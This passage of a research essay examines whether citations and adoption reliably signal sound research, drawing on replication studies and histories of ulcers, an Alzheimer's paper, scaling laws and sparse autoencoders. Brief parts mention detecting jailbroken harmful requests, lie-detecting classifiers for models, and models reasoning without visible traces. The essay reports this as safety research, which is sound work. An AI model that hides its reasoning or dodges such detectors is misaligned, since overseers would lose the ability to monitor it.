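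A clean record doesn't rule out rare failures. If a method has succeeded in *n* independent trials without a failure, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level. Suppose each of the 50 companies tests the classifier on 200 known lies and it catches them all. After those 10,000 successes, the true miss rate could still be as high as about 3 in 10,000. This upper limit would be higher if the companies all used similar test questions, because their trials would not be independent. It also wouldn't apply to a later, more capable model that lied in ways no one had thought to test.

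Adoption is persuasive because the adopter takes a risk, and that risk may also be smaller for safety methods. If a model causes serious harm, people outside the company may bear much of it. A company may gain from installing a well-known safeguard that reassures customers or regulators, whether or not the safeguard works.

The 50 companies' choice would still show that the classifier was affordable, ran on real systems and didn't fail in obvious ways. Their choice would be better evidence if they had also tried hard to defeat the classifier and published the results. Otherwise, they could all use it from 2027 until another team exposed its flaw in 2029.

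## Whether highly cited findings hold up

A replication attempt tests a published claim with new evidence, so it can show whether a finding holds up regardless of how the field received it. If citations indicate that a finding is true, findings that other teams can replicate should tend to have more citations. Most of the evidence on this comes from psychology and neighbouring social sciences, where large projects have repeated hundreds of published studies.

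### A gap of 153 citations

The best-known study, Serra-Garcia and Gneezy's *Nonreplicable publications are cited more than replicable ones* (2021), found that papers whose findings failed to replicate had more citations than those whose findings held up. It examined 80 papers from three replication projects, which covered leading psychology journals, two leading economics journals, and social science experiments in *Nature* and *Science*. A finding counted as replicated if the new experiment gave a statistically significant result in the same direction as the original. Across the full projects, 39 per cent of findings replicated in psychology, 61 per cent in economics, and 62 per cent in *Nature* and *Science*.

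By the end of 2019, the papers that failed to replicate had on average 153 more citations than those that replicated, a gap of about 16 citations a year. Both figures are differences, but some summaries turned them into multiples. UC San Diego's press release, *A New Replication Crisis*, described replicable papers as "cited 153 times less", and a Horizons magazine article, *Non-replicable work is gaining more citations*, gave a figure of up to 300 times. The paper's own wording is misleading, since it gives the yearly gap as "almost 16 times more", though its next sentence and its regression table make clear that it means 16 citations. Gelman and Ting (2024) discuss the confusion in a blog post with the same title as the paper, and Gelman would have preferred a ratio. Papers in the wider data set averaged 438 citations, so a gap of 153 is about a third of the average.

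Before the replications, researchers bet on which findings would hold up. Their bets predicted the results well, so at least some people in these fields could recognise a doubtful finding. Yet the papers the researchers doubted had more citations.

Serra-Garcia and Gneezy suggest that editors and reviewers accept weaker evidence when a result is interesting, although they acknowledge that their data can't test this. A reader commenting on Gelman and Ting's post gave a simpler explanation, that surprising results both attract attention and are more likely to be errors or flukes, so the pattern could arise even if reviewers held every paper to the same standard.

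### Reanalyses of the same papers

Ting objects to sorting papers into "replicable" and "nonreplicable" by whether one new experiment reached statistical significance. Serra-Garcia and Gneezy also used a continuous measure, the replication's effect size divided by the original's. A paper whose effect replicated at its original size had about 85 fewer citations than one whose replication found no effect, but this difference narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance (*p* = 0.057).

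According to another comment, replicators may choose famous papers that they expect to fail. That could create a false link between citations and failure. It is less of a worry here because the three projects drew on all the experimental papers in chosen journals over a set period.

Raff (2022), in *Does the Market of Citations Reward Reproducible Work?*, reanalysed the data and reached a different conclusion. Raff found 139 papers in the files and could not work out why Serra-Garcia and Gneezy used only 80. They probably kept only the papers on which researchers had placed bets, which were 41 of the 100 psychology papers, 18 in economics and 21 in *Nature* and *Science*. Including all 100 psychology papers brings the total to 139.

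None of Raff's six simple regressions found more citations for papers that failed to replicate. Citation counts from Google Scholar showed no clear link with replication, while counts from Semantic Scholar were higher for the replicable papers. Raff attributes these inconsistent results to pooling different fields. Papers in *Nature* and *Science* have more citations than psychology papers and also replicated more often, so a pooled comparison can make replicable papers look more cited even if the reverse is true within each field. Serra-Garcia and Gneezy had avoided this problem by adjusting for the replication project each paper came from.

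Raff then fitted a model that treated each field separately and followed citations year by year, and found no clear link between replication and citations in psychology, economics or general social science. Raff also objects that citation counts vary much more than the original model assumes, but Serra-Garcia and Gneezy used robust standard errors, which allow for that.

The gap was largest among the 21 papers from *Nature* and *Science*, only eight of which failed to replicate. In psychology alone, it was small and not statistically significant. The differences among the three projects could be due to chance, but the overall figure still depends heavily on a few very prominent papers.

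### Larger samples

*Citation counts and journal impact factors do not capture some indicators* (Dougherty and Horne, 2022) examined 190 replication attempts, mostly in psychology, of which 80 succeeded. Citations were only weakly related to replication success, and the data favoured the hypothesis of no relationship. Papers in journals with higher impact factors seemed less likely to replicate, and in a subset of 100 papers, findings that researchers had rated as surprising replicated less often, but the evidence for both patterns was inconclusive.

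They also measured quality without replications, using software to check whether the statistics reported in 45,144 articles were consistent with the stated conclusions. About 12.6 per cent had at least one inconsistency that changed whether a result was significant. These articles averaged 52.1 citations, against 46.8 for the rest. After adjustment for journal impact factor, area of psychology, year and other differences, citations were unrelated to the rate of errors.

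Wu, Yang and Uzzi (2023), in *A discipline-wide investigation of the replicability of Psychology papers*, covered far more papers, over 14,000, by using a machine-learning model to estimate how likely each was to replicate. Estimated replicability was unrelated to a paper's own citations, higher when its authors were more cited overall, and lower when it had received more media attention. But *Replicating replicability modeling of psychology papers* points out that the 388 studies used to train the model included duplicates, and that the model's estimates also tracked features such as writing style. The 2023 study therefore adds less evidence than its size suggests.

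The newest results come from SCORE, a programme funded by the US defence research agency DARPA to find ways of measuring confidence in published claims. It involved 865 researchers, according to the Center for Open Science's *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility* (2026). *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioral sciences* (Tyner, Abatayo and colleagues, 2026) reports the programme's attempts to replicate 164 papers from 54 journals. By the usual significance test, 49.3 per cent of the papers replicated. The median correlation was 0.25 in the original studies and 0.10 in the replications.

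Tyner and colleagues did not examine what distinguished the papers that replicated, but a companion paper did. In *Assessments of Credibility in the Social and Behavioral Sciences*, Abatayo and colleagues (2026) compared three kinds of check: new data, a rerun of the original analysis on the original data, and different analyses of the original data. The correlations between these checks were 0.30, −0.04 and −0.23, though the way the researchers chose papers probably distorted one of them. Other possible signs of credibility had a median absolute correlation of only 0.08 with the checks. That figure summarises many indicators, so it isn't an estimate for citations. But no single proxy can closely track all three checks when they agree so little with one another.

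SCORE also found that people and machines predicted replication only modestly well, with a median correlation of 0.23 between predictions and results. The successful bets in the earlier projects may therefore overstate how well experts can predict it.

### Why the studies disagree

Whether a finding counts as replicated depends on the measure used. Tyner and colleagues applied 13 measures of success to their results, and the share of papers that passed ranged from 28.6 to 74.8 per cent. Some measures require only that the effect appear again, while others count a replication as a failure if the effect is much smaller or larger than in the original study. A highly cited paper that reported a real but exaggerated effect could pass the first kind of test and fail the second.

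The samples also cover a narrow part of the range of citation counts. Lewandowsky and Oberauer (2020), in *Low replicability can support robust and efficient science*, found that nearly 40 per cent of psychology articles had five or fewer citations after three years, and only 1.3 per cent had more than 50. Replication projects mostly draw on prominent journals, so they can show whether a paper with 800 citations is more reliable than one with 300, but they provide little evidence about papers that almost nobody cites. If many of those papers are neglected because they are poor, citations would be more informative across all papers than these studies suggest.

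Studies in more technical fields have found positive links between reproducibility and citations. In Raff's separate analysis of machine-learning papers, those whose results an independent team could reproduce had higher citation rates, as did those that came with code. The medical papers in Raff's main analysis showed a similar pattern. In systems biology, where researchers build mathematical models of living systems, *Bayesian estimation reveals that reproducible models in Systems Biology get more citations* found that papers with reproducible models averaged 3.4 more citations than the others between 2013 and 2020, or about 30 per cent more.

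One plausible reason is that people who cite a model or method often have to run it, so they find out if it doesn't work. A psychologist, by contrast, can cite an experiment without repeating it. Another possibility is that reproducible papers are clearer and better documented, which makes them easier to use whether or not their central claims are true. Raff also warns that shared code preserves a method's flaws, so a second team can reproduce a mistake.

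### The more cited of two papers

To interpret a test that uses pairs of papers, a tester needs to know how often the more cited paper in a pair is the one that replicates. The average difference in citations between papers that replicate and papers that don't doesn't show this, because a few papers with thousands of citations can raise an average without changing which paper is more cited in many pairs.

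Dougherty and Horne's results allow a rough estimate. In their model, the odds that a finding replicates are proportional to its number of citations (plus one) raised to a power, *b*. Take two papers from the same area and year, and suppose that exactly one of them replicates. If the more cited paper has *R* times as many citations as the other, the chance that it is the one that replicates is about

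*R*ᵇ/(1 + *R*ᵇ)

With citations as the only predictor, they estimated *b* at 0.068, with a 95 per cent interval from −0.141 to 0.281. If one paper has three times as many citations as the other, *R*ᵇ is about 1.08, and the chance is 1.08/2.08, or 52 per cent. In a second version of the model, which also included the journal's impact factor and the number of authors, they estimated *b* at 0.237.

| Ratio of citations | Chance that the more cited paper replicates, using citations alone (95% interval) | Chance with equal journal impact factors and numbers of authors (95% interval) |
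|---|---|---|
| 2 to 1 | 51% (48–55%) | 54% (50–58%) |
| 3 to 1 | 52% (46–58%) | 56% (50–63%) |
| 10 to 1 | 54% (42–66%) | 63% (49–76%) |

The estimates from citations alone are closer to most tests of research judgment, since Tong and colleagues match papers by field and date but not by journal. By these estimates, choosing the more cited paper is slightly better than tossing a coin for picking the finding that holds up, though the data can't rule out that it's slightly worse. Serra-Garcia and Gneezy's results suggest that it may well be worse among papers in the most prestigious journals.

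The calculation leaves out pairs in which both findings replicate or neither does. In this sample, where 42 per cent of the findings replicated, those make up about half of all random pairs, and replication can't show which paper in them is better. The calculation also assumes that *b* is the same at every citation level and that the replications gave the right verdicts. Wrong verdicts would hide some of any real link, but probably not much. If they reversed one pair in five, for reasons unrelated to citations, the true figure for a threefold gap would be (0.52 − 0.20)/0.60, or about 53 per cent.

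If *p* is 0.52 instead of the illustrative 0.60 used earlier, a judge that agrees with citations 83 per cent of the time could pick the replicable paper in anywhere from 35 to 69 per cent of these pairs.

### After a failed replication

Serra-Garcia and Gneezy found no significant change in the citation gap after the replication results came out, which suggests that researchers did not stop citing the failed findings and that citation counts did not become a better guide over time. Of about 2,000 later papers that cited the failed findings, only 12 per cent acknowledged the failure or mentioned conflicting evidence. The share was 15 per cent for findings from *Nature* and *Science*, 12 per cent in psychology and 9 per cent in economics.

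Von Hippel (2022), in *Is Psychological Science Self-Correcting?*, followed 98 psychology articles published in 2008. Failure to replicate reduced citations by 5 to 9 per cent, too little to distinguish from chance. Fewer than 3 per cent of papers citing the original articles also cited the replication.

*Failing to replicate predicts citation declines in psychology* (Clark, Connor and Isch, 2023) found a clearer decline in a larger sample of 228 psychology papers that had failed to replicate. The papers later averaged 20.8 citations a year, 14 per cent below the 24.1 predicted from their earlier citation history, and the gap grew with time. The study had no comparison group of papers that replicated, so other criticism of the same work might explain part of the drop. The result doesn't necessarily contradict the two earlier studies, which included fewer failed replications and could easily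 have missed a drop of this size.

Retraction, in which a journal withdraws a paper, seems to reduce citations more than a failed replication does. Serra-Garcia and Gneezy cite earlier research showing that papers receive significantly fewer citations after retraction. The journal puts a retraction notice on the paper itself, but readers may never see a failed replication published in another journal.

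A 14 per cent drop would rarely change which of two papers counts as the right answer. If a failed paper falls from 24 citations a year to 21, it still has more than a sound paper that gets 18. The drop also comes too late to affect a test with a horizon of 12 or 15 months, since a typical paper in Clark and colleagues' sample appeared in 2007 and failed to replicate in 2017.

### Established papers in large fields

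Corrections may also be slower in larger fields. In *Slowed canonical progress in large fields of science* (2021), Chu and Evans analysed 90 million papers from many disciplines. *Analyzing some concepts of immune regulation of the last three decades*, an immunologist's essay, reports their finding that as a field publishes more, new papers gain less ground in its citations and the canon becomes harder to challenge. According to the essay, most disciplines now publish about 16 times as many papers as they did fifty years ago. Researchers can't read everything, which may strengthen the cumulative advantage of highly cited papers.

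*Large-scale investigation of the reasons why potentially important genes are ignored* describes a similar pattern in a study of 250 fields and gives an example from biology. Researchers continue to ignore some promising human genes that they could study with existing technology. Possible reasons include the lack of earlier work to build on, the availability of laboratory materials, grant funding and the career prospects of junior researchers.

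A field's citation patterns can stay stable because its canon is right, so stability doesn't prove that the field is stuck. But it does mean that citations in a large field may respond slowly when the canon is wrong. Machine learning is becoming such a field, judging by the growth in conference submissions. Matching papers by date doesn't remove any advantage a new paper gets from extending the canon instead of disputing it.

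### Importance and untested fields

A finding can replicate and still not matter, so replication measures only part of quality. Citations might track importance better than they track truth, but the replication studies had no separate measure of importance to test this. Researchers can also have good reasons to pursue claims that will probably fail. Tyner and colleagues note that exploring unlikely possibilities produces many false leads and occasional large rewards, so nobody knows the ideal replication rate.

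They also warn that a successful replication can repeat the original study's mistake. For example, a second team could use the same kind of test questions as the invented paper A and reproduce its classifier's accuracy without discovering the flaw.

Many influential findings have never had a comparable second test. *Estimating the replicability of highly cited clinical research (2004–2018)* identified 89 highly cited clinical studies and found eligible replications for only 24. In machine-learning theory, the central results are often proofs, which need checking more than repeating. AI safety has few independent replications. Raff's evidence on machine learning comes from papers that one researcher tried to reproduce, many chosen out of personal interest.

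The 52 per cent estimate therefore applies mainly to psychology experiments. The figure could be higher in AI safety, because other researchers can often run a method themselves. It could also be lower for methods whose failures are hard to see, such as lie detectors.

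## Influential ideas that were wrong and neglected ideas that were right

A replication tests a finding once, but researchers in a field can change their minds about an idea several times over the decades. Whether a judge who backed the idea is marked right or wrong may therefore depend on when the tester checks. The histories of a few famous ideas give some sense of how much the date matters.

### The cause of ulcers

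For much of the twentieth century, doctors blamed peptic ulcers (sores in the lining of the stomach or upper intestine) mainly on acid and stress. In 1984, Barry Marshall and Robin Warren, two Australian doctors, proposed that a bacterium now called *Helicobacter pylori* was responsible. They won a Nobel Prize in 2005.

Radomski, Šešelja and Naumann (2021), in *Rethinking the history of peptic ulcer disease*, searched the medical literature from the ten years before Eddy Palmer's 1954 study and found that researchers had largely abandoned the bacterial theory of peptic ulcers before he published. In the usual account, the theory was a serious rival to the acid theory until Palmer, a prominent gastroenterologist, reported finding no bacteria in the stomach linings of 1,180 people. His method was unsuitable for detecting spiral bacteria, but his authority supposedly closed the question for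 decades.

Researchers had good reasons to doubt that bacteria caused ulcers. Early in the twentieth century, one researcher linked ulcers to *Bacillus coli*, but others could not reproduce the result. Edward Rosenow blamed streptococci that spread through the blood from infected teeth and tonsils, and recommended removing the infected parts. Others could not replicate his findings either, and the treatment was dangerous. Lester Dragstedt showed that high acidity alone could cause ulcers, and his operation to cut the nerve that controls acid secretion was the most reliable treatment until the late 1970s.

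People have also exaggerated the hostility to Marshall and Warren. *Publish or perish*, an essay on scientific publishing, says "Nobody believed them". But Kate, Maroju and Ananthakrishnan (2013), in *Helicobacter pylori Infection and Upper Gastrointestinal Disorders*, recall that isolating the bacterium generated excitement. *Helicobacter pylori-Induced Chronic Gastritis and Assessing Risks for Gastric Cancer* describes great scepticism at first and acceptance within a few years. *Managing dangerous liaisons* notes that the World Health Organization's cancer agency had classified the bacterium as a human carcinogen by 1994.

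A judge who backed Marshall and Warren in 1984 would have looked right within ten years, but one who backed the bacterial theory in 1954 would have looked wrong after two, five and ten years and still been in a small minority after thirty.

### A retracted paper on Alzheimer's disease

In 2006, Sylvain Lesné, Karen Ashe and colleagues reported in *Nature* that they had found a cluster of amyloid-beta protein, Aβ\*56, in the brains of mice with memory problems. When they injected it into healthy young rats, the rats' memory got worse. This seemed to be direct evidence that a specific form of amyloid causes memory loss.

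By 2022 the paper had about 2,300 citations, and only a handful of basic research papers on Alzheimer's published since 2006 had more. That July, *Science* published an investigation based on the work of the neuroscientist Matthew Schrag, who had found signs that someone had altered the paper's images of protein bands. *Nature* retracted the paper in 2024 with the agreement of every author except Lesné.

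A judge who chose this paper would have scored well on a citation-based test two, five and ten years later, and probably still would today, because a retraction doesn't remove the citations a paper already has. Yet there was a warning within two years, when Dennis Selkoe's laboratory at Harvard reported in 2008 that it could not find Aβ\*56 in human tissue or fluids.

The retraction removed evidence for the claim without proving it false. Ashe accepted that the images had been manipulated but stood by the conclusions, and her laboratory reported in 2024 that it had found Aβ\*56 again. The wider theory that amyloid drives Alzheimer's is older than the paper and doesn't depend on it. Two recent drugs that clear amyloid from the brain slow the disease modestly.

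### Neural networks before 2012

In the 1960s, researchers had high hopes for the perceptron, a simple neural network. In its most basic form, it multiplies each of two inputs by a weight, adds the results and outputs "yes" if the total exceeds a threshold. In their 1969 book *Perceptrons*, Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert proved that such single-layer networks have severe limits.

A standard example is a task in which the network should output 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1, and 0 otherwise. It must output 1 when either input alone is 1, so *w*₁ and *w*₂ must both exceed *t*. It must output 0 when both inputs are 0, so *t* can't be negative. But then *w*₁ + *w*₂ is more than 2*t*, which is at least *t*, so the network also outputs 1 when both inputs are 1, and no choice of weights works.

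A second layer solves the problem of detecting when exactly one of two inputs is on, because one unit can detect "at least one" and another "both". Minsky and Papert knew that more layers could do more, but they judged intuitively that extending their study to multilayer systems would be "sterile". Funding and interest declined. Paul Werbos described a way to train such networks in his 1974 thesis, but it got little attention. In 1986, David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams popularised a similar method, backpropagation, and interest surged.

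Interest in neural networks faded again in the 1990s, when methods such as support vector machines did as well or better on the small datasets of the time and were easier to analyse. In 2000, the organisers of NeurIPS, a conference then known mainly for neural networks, pointed out that papers with "neural networks" in the title were less likely to be accepted. Opinion changed for good in 2012, when a deep network called AlexNet won an image-recognition contest with an error rate of 15.3 per cent, against 26.2 per cent for the runner-up. AlexNet learned from 1.2 million labelled images on two graphics chips, resources that nobody had in 1974.

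### How to spend a training budget

In January 2020, Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI published a rule for making the best use of a given amount of computing power when training a language model. The cost of training is roughly

*C* = 6*ND*

operations, where *N* is the number of parameters and *D* the number of tokens of text. A developer can therefore spend a larger budget on a bigger model, more text or both. Kaplan and colleagues estimated that the best *N* grows in proportion to *C*^0.73 and the best *D* to *C*^0.27. With 100 times the computing power, a developer should make the model 29 times as large but use only 3.5 times as much text.

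In March 2022, Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind concluded that model size and training data should both grow in proportion to about *C*^0.5, where *C* is training compute. With a hundred times more compute, each would grow about tenfold. To test this, they trained Chinchilla, a model with about 70 billion parameters, on roughly 20 tokens per parameter. It outperformed larger models trained with similar amounts of compute. GPT-3, whose size was influenced by Kaplan's earlier scaling rule, had 175 billion parameters and was trained on fewer than two tokens per parameter.

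Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024), in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, traced the difference by reproducing the original result and correcting it one step at a time. Kaplan and colleagues had reported an exponent of 0.88 before an adjustment for batch size brought it down to 0.73. On one dataset, Porian and colleagues first got 0.84. Then they changed the following:

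- **The cost of the output layer.** This layer scores every possible next token, and Kaplan and colleagues had left it out of their calculation. The omission understated the cost by about 10 per cent for the larger models and 90 per cent for the smallest. Including it lowered the exponent to 0.71.
- **Warmup.** Training starts with small steps that gradually get bigger. Kaplan and colleagues used the same long warmup for every model, so small models needed extra text just to get through it. At small budgets, this made text look more valuable than it was. A shorter warmup for smaller models lowered the exponent to 0.60.
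- **Optimizer settings.** With one large batch size for all models, the small ones took only a few hundred training steps. Choosing the batch size, learning rate and Adam's β₂ separately for each size brought the exponent to 0.50.

Hoffmann and colleagues had suggested a different cause, that Kaplan's group had not matched the learning rate decay to the length of each training run. After fixing the warmup, Porian and colleagues corrected only this mismatch, and the exponent fell only slightly, from 0.60 to 0.57. Hoffmann and colleagues seem to have been right about how to divide the budget and mostly wrong about why the earlier answer differed. As with batch normalization, a test based on adoption would not have revealed the error in the explanation.

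Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, attribute much of the gap to how Kaplan and colleagues counted parameters, combined with the small size of their models. Kaplan's group left out the embeddings, which convert tokens into numbers and make up about half of a 20-million-parameter model but very little of a huge one. Pearce and Song took the Chinchilla formula, left out the embeddings, simulated models of the sizes Kaplan's group had used, and got an exponent between 0.74 and 0.78. The two explanations overlap, since both involve leaving out parts of the model that matter most at small sizes.

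A judge who had backed Kaplan's rule would have looked right after two years. After five, the judge would have looked wrong by adoption but still right by citations, because every paper that corrected the rule also cited it.

### Sparse autoencoders, an open case

Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) are a popular tool for reading a network's internal features. AI safety researchers want to know which concepts a language model is using when it answers, but single neurons often seem to respond to several unrelated things. The leading explanation has been superposition, the idea that a network stores more concepts than it has neurons by spreading each concept across many neurons.

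An SAE is a second network that tries to undo this. It takes the model's activations at some layer, a list of numbers *x*, and approximates them as a sum of a few patterns from a large learned dictionary:

*x̂* = *b* + Σ *f*ᵢ*d*ᵢ

Here *b* is a constant, each *d*ᵢ is a pattern and each *f*ᵢ is the strength of that pattern, which is never negative and usually zero. Training commonly minimises ‖*x* − *x̂*‖² + λΣ*f*ᵢ. The first term penalises inaccurate reconstruction and the second discourages using many patterns at once. Researchers then look at the texts that activate each pattern, or "latent", and try to name the concept it stands for.

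Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) became popular in 2023 after early successes on small models. Some researchers had doubts even while enthusiasm was high. In *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, Bushnaq (2024) warned that replacing a model's activations at one layer with an SAE's reconstruction usually made the model perform like one trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power.

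In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported testing whether SAEs helped with a practical task, detecting harmful requests, including ones disguised by jailbreaks that had not appeared in training. The simplest approach was a linear probe, which learns from labelled examples how much weight to give each number in *x*. It was almost perfect, even on the new jailbreaks. A probe limited to one SAE latent could not fit even the training examples. A probe with about 20 latents did well on familiar kinds of request but distinctly worse on unfamiliar ones. Training the SAE further on chat data closed only about half the gap.

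Linear probes also did worse on the SAE's reconstruction than on the original activations, which suggests that the SAE had lost relevant information. But the latents helped the team notice accidental formatting differences between the harmful and harmless examples.

The team made fundamental SAE research a lower priority, citing its own result and parallel failures by other groups. For example, *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) found that simple methods could match the apparent advantages of SAEs in probing. But Smith and colleagues still expected SAEs to remain helpful in some situations, especially for exploring mysterious failures.

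Sam Marks, an interpretability researcher, objected that the experiment did not test what SAEs are for. He argued that even a perfect SAE might not help, because a classifier restricted to a few clear concepts need not generalise better than an unrestricted one. If so, the result is evidence against a particular use of interpretability more than against SAEs. Another commenter pointed out that the model's concept of harm might differ slightly from the benchmark's. An SAE could then describe the model faithfully and still perform worse than a probe trained on the benchmark's labels. One of the researchers replied that people cared about detecting harmful intent, and that the gap was large enough to be a bad sign, even if a small one would have been acceptable.

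Later evidence is mixed. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues found that SAEs recovered only 9 per cent of the true features in an artificial setting where those features were known. Anthropic's June 2026 *Circuits Updates* still described SAEs as a valuable tool and presented a new variant. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, a working hypothesis published in October 2026, Cammarata argues that researchers misread the original evidence for superposition. From preliminary checks of one large language model, Cammarata estimates that about 90 per cent of neurons' positive or negative responses have one main job. If that holds up, researchers could often study neurons directly. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *I Can See Everything*, calls the work important but warns that this estimate is not directly comparable with earlier ones, some of which were below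 2 per cent.

Anthropic's interpretability team had mainly aimed to understand networks fully by breaking them into interpretable components. It now concentrates on work likely to help AI safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months (Lindsey, *Interpretability team priorities update*, 3 December 2026). Several of Lindsey's reasons for the change have little to do with whether SAEs work. Anthropic needs to investigate misbehaviour by current models, and it worries that newer models do more of their thinking without writing it down.

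*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) introduced an alternative to sparse autoencoders (SAEs). One model describes activations in ordinary sentences, and a second tries to rebuild the activations from the description. Anthropic used this method to audit Claude Opus 4.6 before release. If tools like this replace SAEs, the number of SAE users will fall whether or not SAEs did what their inventors hoped.

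### Verdicts by horizon

The table gives rough estimates of how each judgment would have scored on citations or adoption. They are based on the history because nobody ran such tests at the time.

| Judgment, and year the judge made it | 2 years | 5 years | 10 years | 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bacteria cause most ulcers (1954) | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong |
| Bacteria cause most ulcers (1984) | Disputed | Gaining support | Right | Right |
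| The Aβ\*56 paper is important (2006) | Right | Right | Right | Due in 2036 |
| Multilayer neural networks will succeed (1974) | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | Mostly wrong |
| Multilayer neural networks will succeed (1986) | Right | Right | Right by citations, fading in use | Right |
| Kaplan's rule is the best way to divide a budget (2020) | Right | Right by citations, wrong by adoption | Due in 2030 | Due in 2050 |
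| SAEs are a good way to understand models (2023) | Right by citations, disputed by adoption | Due in 2028 | Due in 2033 | Due in 2053 |

Waiting longer to evaluate a judgment helps in some cases but not others. Someone who backed neural networks in 1974 would have looked wrong for 12 years, until interest revived, and would have waited 38 years for lasting success. Someone who backed them in 1986 would have looked right almost at once. Waiting ten years instead of two would not have exposed the problem with the Aβ\*56 paper.

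### Wrong or superseded

An idea can be replaced without having been wrong. Support vector machines were a sensible choice in 2000, given the data and computers available, and they still work. A judge who recommended them then for a five-year project gave good advice, although deep networks later replaced them for most of the same tasks. By contrast, Kaplan's exponent was already a poor guide in 2020 because it came from measurement errors.

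Most of the ideas in the table were partly right and partly wrong. Acid does contribute to ulcers, and doctors still prescribe drugs that reduce it alongside antibiotics. The error was to treat acid and stress as a sufficient explanation. Kaplan's group was right that a model's loss falls predictably as its size and training data grow, and researchers may be returning to part of its formula. *Skaling* (2026) combines the way Kaplan's formula links model size and data with the exponents from Chinchilla's formula. On one large set of training runs, the combined formula's error in predicting the loss of larger models was about a third of the Chinchilla formula's. Kaplan's original formula did worse than Chinchilla's in *Tokens-per-Parameter Coverage Is Critical for Robust LLM Scaling Law Extrapolation* (2026), which fitted both to runs with a fixed ratio of tokens to parameters and used them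 to predict runs with other ratios. Kaplan's explained 50 per cent of the variation on average and Chinchilla's 78 per cent.

Developers have also moved away from Chinchilla's ratio of 20 tokens per parameter, and the large models trained with Muon used many times more. Hoffmann and colleagues asked how to get the lowest loss from a training budget, so this shift doesn't make them wrong. Companies that serve millions of users also have to pay to run the model, so they may prefer a smaller one trained for longer.

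An answer key that records only whether people still use an idea treats all of these alike.

### Why backing neglected ideas is a poor rule

The ulcer story is weak evidence that good judges should side with outsiders. People retell such stories because they are surprising, and few write histories of neglected ideas that turned out to be worthless. Philosophers of science had used the ulcer case as a central example of how one widely shared result can make a whole field drop a good idea too soon. Radomski and colleagues argue that the case doesn't fit, and that other examples may be hard to find.

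Doubting the popular view also doesn't help a judge choose among the alternatives. A doctor in 1950 who thought that acid didn't fully explain ulcers could have turned to Rosenow's theory that infected teeth caused them, or to Franz Alexander's theory that they came from suppressed wishes, such as the desire to be fed.

Suppose a judge compares 1,000 pairs of rival ideas. Each pair has one popular idea and one neglected idea, and the neglected idea is better in 20 of the pairs. A correct choice is worth 20 points in those pairs, because an overlooked truth can change a whole field, and 1 point in the rest. These numbers are invented, since nobody knows the real ones.

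| Judge | Correct choices | Total value |
|---|---|---|
| Always backs the popular idea | 980 (98%) | 980 |
| Always backs the neglected idea | 20 (2%) | 400 |
| Spots half of the neglected ideas that are better, and wrongly backs 5% of the rest | 941 (94.1%) | 1,131 |

The judge who always backs neglected ideas does badly, even though each success is worth 20 times as much as an ordinary one. Each would have to be worth more than 49 times as much for this judge to beat the first, because there are 49 ordinary pairs for every exceptional one. The third judge produces the most value but scores almost four points lower than the first on pairwise accuracy. This happens even with a perfect answer key, because accuracy counts every pair equally. With a key based on early popularity, the first judge would score 100 per cent.

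The third judge needs some discernment to come out ahead. Finding 10 of the 20 overlooked ideas gains 200 points, but wrongly backing 200 neglected ideas, about 20 per cent of the ordinary pairs, would cancel that gain. The judge must therefore be about two and a half times as likely to back a neglected idea when it is better as when it isn't.

One objection is that if a hundred teams are already pursuing a popular idea, one more may add little. Suppose this reduces the value of a correct choice in an ordinary pair from 1 point to 0.4. Always backing the popular idea is then worth 392 points, slightly less than the 400 from always backing the neglected one. Crowding can therefore be a good reason for some researchers to work on long shots, but not to believe they are true. A test should make clear whether the task is to pick the idea more worth working on or the one more likely to be true.

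### Judgment or luck

Someone who backed neural networks in 1974 may have had unusual insight or may simply have liked unpopular ideas. One success is weak evidence of insight when many people are guessing. Suppose that 1,000 people each back five unpopular ideas. Ten of them have real insight, and each of their choices has a 30 per cent chance of success. For the other 990, the chance is 2 per cent. About 95 of the 990 will have at least one success (990 × (1 − 0.98⁵)), as will about eight of the ten with insight, so only about 8 per cent of the people with a success will have real insight.

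Two successes are considerably better evidence of insight than one. About four of the ordinary guessers and five of the insightful people would have at least two, so slightly more than half of that group would be insightful. A tester who wants to know whether an AI system can spot neglected ideas would therefore need many such cases, and confirmed ones are rare and take a long time to appear.

The reasons behind a judgment can help us assess it when there are few results. Rosenow was right that bacteria cause ulcers but wrong about which bacteria, where they lived and how to treat them, so he deserves little credit for the theory's eventual success. A doctor who questioned Palmer's study in 1954 because of its staining method would deserve much more credit. Freedberg and Barron had already pointed out the problem in a paper that Palmer cited.

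A careful reader of Kaplan's paper in 2020 could have found a reason to doubt its rule. Porian and colleagues point out that, in one of the paper's figures, the best training length for many budgets was shorter than the warmup or close to it. That reader's doubts would have been well founded even if Hoffmann and colleagues had never trained Chinchilla. Likewise, Bushnaq identified a measurable weakness of SAEs in 2024, so his criticism was a good one even if SAEs turn out to be useful.

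## How well AI models predict reception, and what they have learned

One successful long shot is weak evidence of a person's insight. An AI model can judge a thousand pairs of papers in an afternoon, so luck has little effect on its score, but it is harder to tell which skill the score reflects. Four studies have tested models against citations, journal prestige or awards. Their results seem to conflict, since models did very well in one and little better than chance in others.

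### A judge trained on citations

Tong and colleagues trained a family of models called Scientific Judge on their 720,341 citation pairs. They started from existing models, mostly from Alibaba's open Qwen series. In each pair, the more cited paper had to lead by at least 8 citations and by at least 30 per cent of its own count. Physics papers made up 83 per cent of the pairs.

For each pair, the model writes eight answers, each with its own reasoning. The training program gives each answer a reward of 1 for a right choice or 0 for a wrong one, then subtracts the average of the eight rewards and divides by their standard deviation. If six answers are right, each of the six gets (1 − 0.75)/0.43, or about +0.58, and the two wrong ones each get about −1.73. Training makes answers with positive values more likely and answers with negative values less likely. Only the final choice affects the reward,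 so a bad reason that happens to predict citations gets the same reward as a good one.

The best judge, built on a Qwen3 model with 30 billion parameters, improved on every test:

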